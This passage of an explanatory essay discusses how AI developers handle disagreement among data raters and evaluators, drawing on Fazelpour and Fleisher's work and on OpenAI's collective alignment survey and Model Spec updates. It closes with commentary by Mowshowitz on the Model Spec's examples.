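Developers who know the cause of a disagreement still have to decide whether a minority view should influence the system. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, argue that developers often suppress disagreement without good reason, but that some minority views aren't worth preserving. They ask whether a disagreement can improve what a group knows.

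By this standard, disagreement can matter on questions of fact too. In one of their examples, an evaluator notices that a chatbot's answer threatens someone's privacy, because she knows of another dataset that someone could combine with it. The other evaluators miss the risk, so a majority vote discards her judgement as an outlier, even though she is in effect the expert the developer should have consulted. Specialists who label medical data can also disagree for good reasons.

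Fazelpour and Fleisher apply the same reasoning to hate speech. People who have experienced a form of prejudice and discussed it with others may recognise it where others don't. Recruiting a few more raters of the right age or ethnicity may not supply this knowledge, because it comes from those experiences and discussions. They suggest working with community leaders and advocacy groups, who are more likely to have it.

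One proposal is to ask raters for their reasons and let them respond to one another. A view can then lose weight if it rests on a factual mistake or a fallacy, or gain weight if it rests on independent evidence. Even an unresolved disagreement is useful, because it gives a developer reason to be less confident in a system trained on those labels. Discussion takes time and can cause friction, so the proposal is to arrange it where disagreement is most informative.

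The same standard affects how a chatbot should present a dispute. Fazelpour and Fleisher favour giving competing views equal space when they are equally well justified, and space in proportion to their support when there is a justified consensus. If 97% of specialists agree for good reasons, giving the other 3% half the space would mislead the reader.

Someone still has to judge which views are equally justified. A proof can settle this for a mathematical question, but when the question is whether eating meat is wrong, people may disagree about what counts as a good justification, and the answer then depends partly on the developer's judgement. The proposal helps most with disputes that depend partly on facts. For disputes about values alone, fairness to the people affected may be a better reason to preserve dissent than any gain in knowledge. Fazelpour and Fleisher mostly set aside such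 moral and political reasons.

### What one developer has published

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In 2025, OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide about how models should behave and compared their views with the document. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that respondents largely agreed with the Model Spec, and that the company made some changes where they did not.

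This resembles escalation to an authority more than a search for the correct answer. A random sample of 1,000 people can measure an even split to within about 3 percentage points, but the result doesn't determine what a chatbot should do about the split. OpenAI made that decision and set general rules, which avoids the inconsistency of sending each case to a different reviewer. Whether a company should have this authority over so many users is a separate question.

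OpenAI has tried to limit its own role. In March 2026, it said it wants models to follow instructions from the company, developers and users in a set order of priority, even when some people would dislike the result. It argued that if models chose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". An earlier version of the Model Spec also committed the company to intellectual freedom, which OpenAI describes as letting people explore and debate ideas without arbitrary restrictions.

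OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement where instructions don't cover a situation. Several parts of the new version correspond to causes in the table at the start of this section. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), models should be truthful about their uncertainty, which matters when knowledge is missing. They should also use earlier conversations and other context to work out what a person intends, which helps with unclear requests, and strengthen people's ability to understand and choose for themselves, which suits value disputes and options that a person can't rank.

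With general values like these, the model has to diagnose the cause itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thinks the Model Spec is solid overall but criticises many of its new examples for having obvious answers, which don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. For split votes, more useful examples might pair two similar prompts, one unclear and one contested, and explain why the chatbot should ask a question about the first and present several views on the second.
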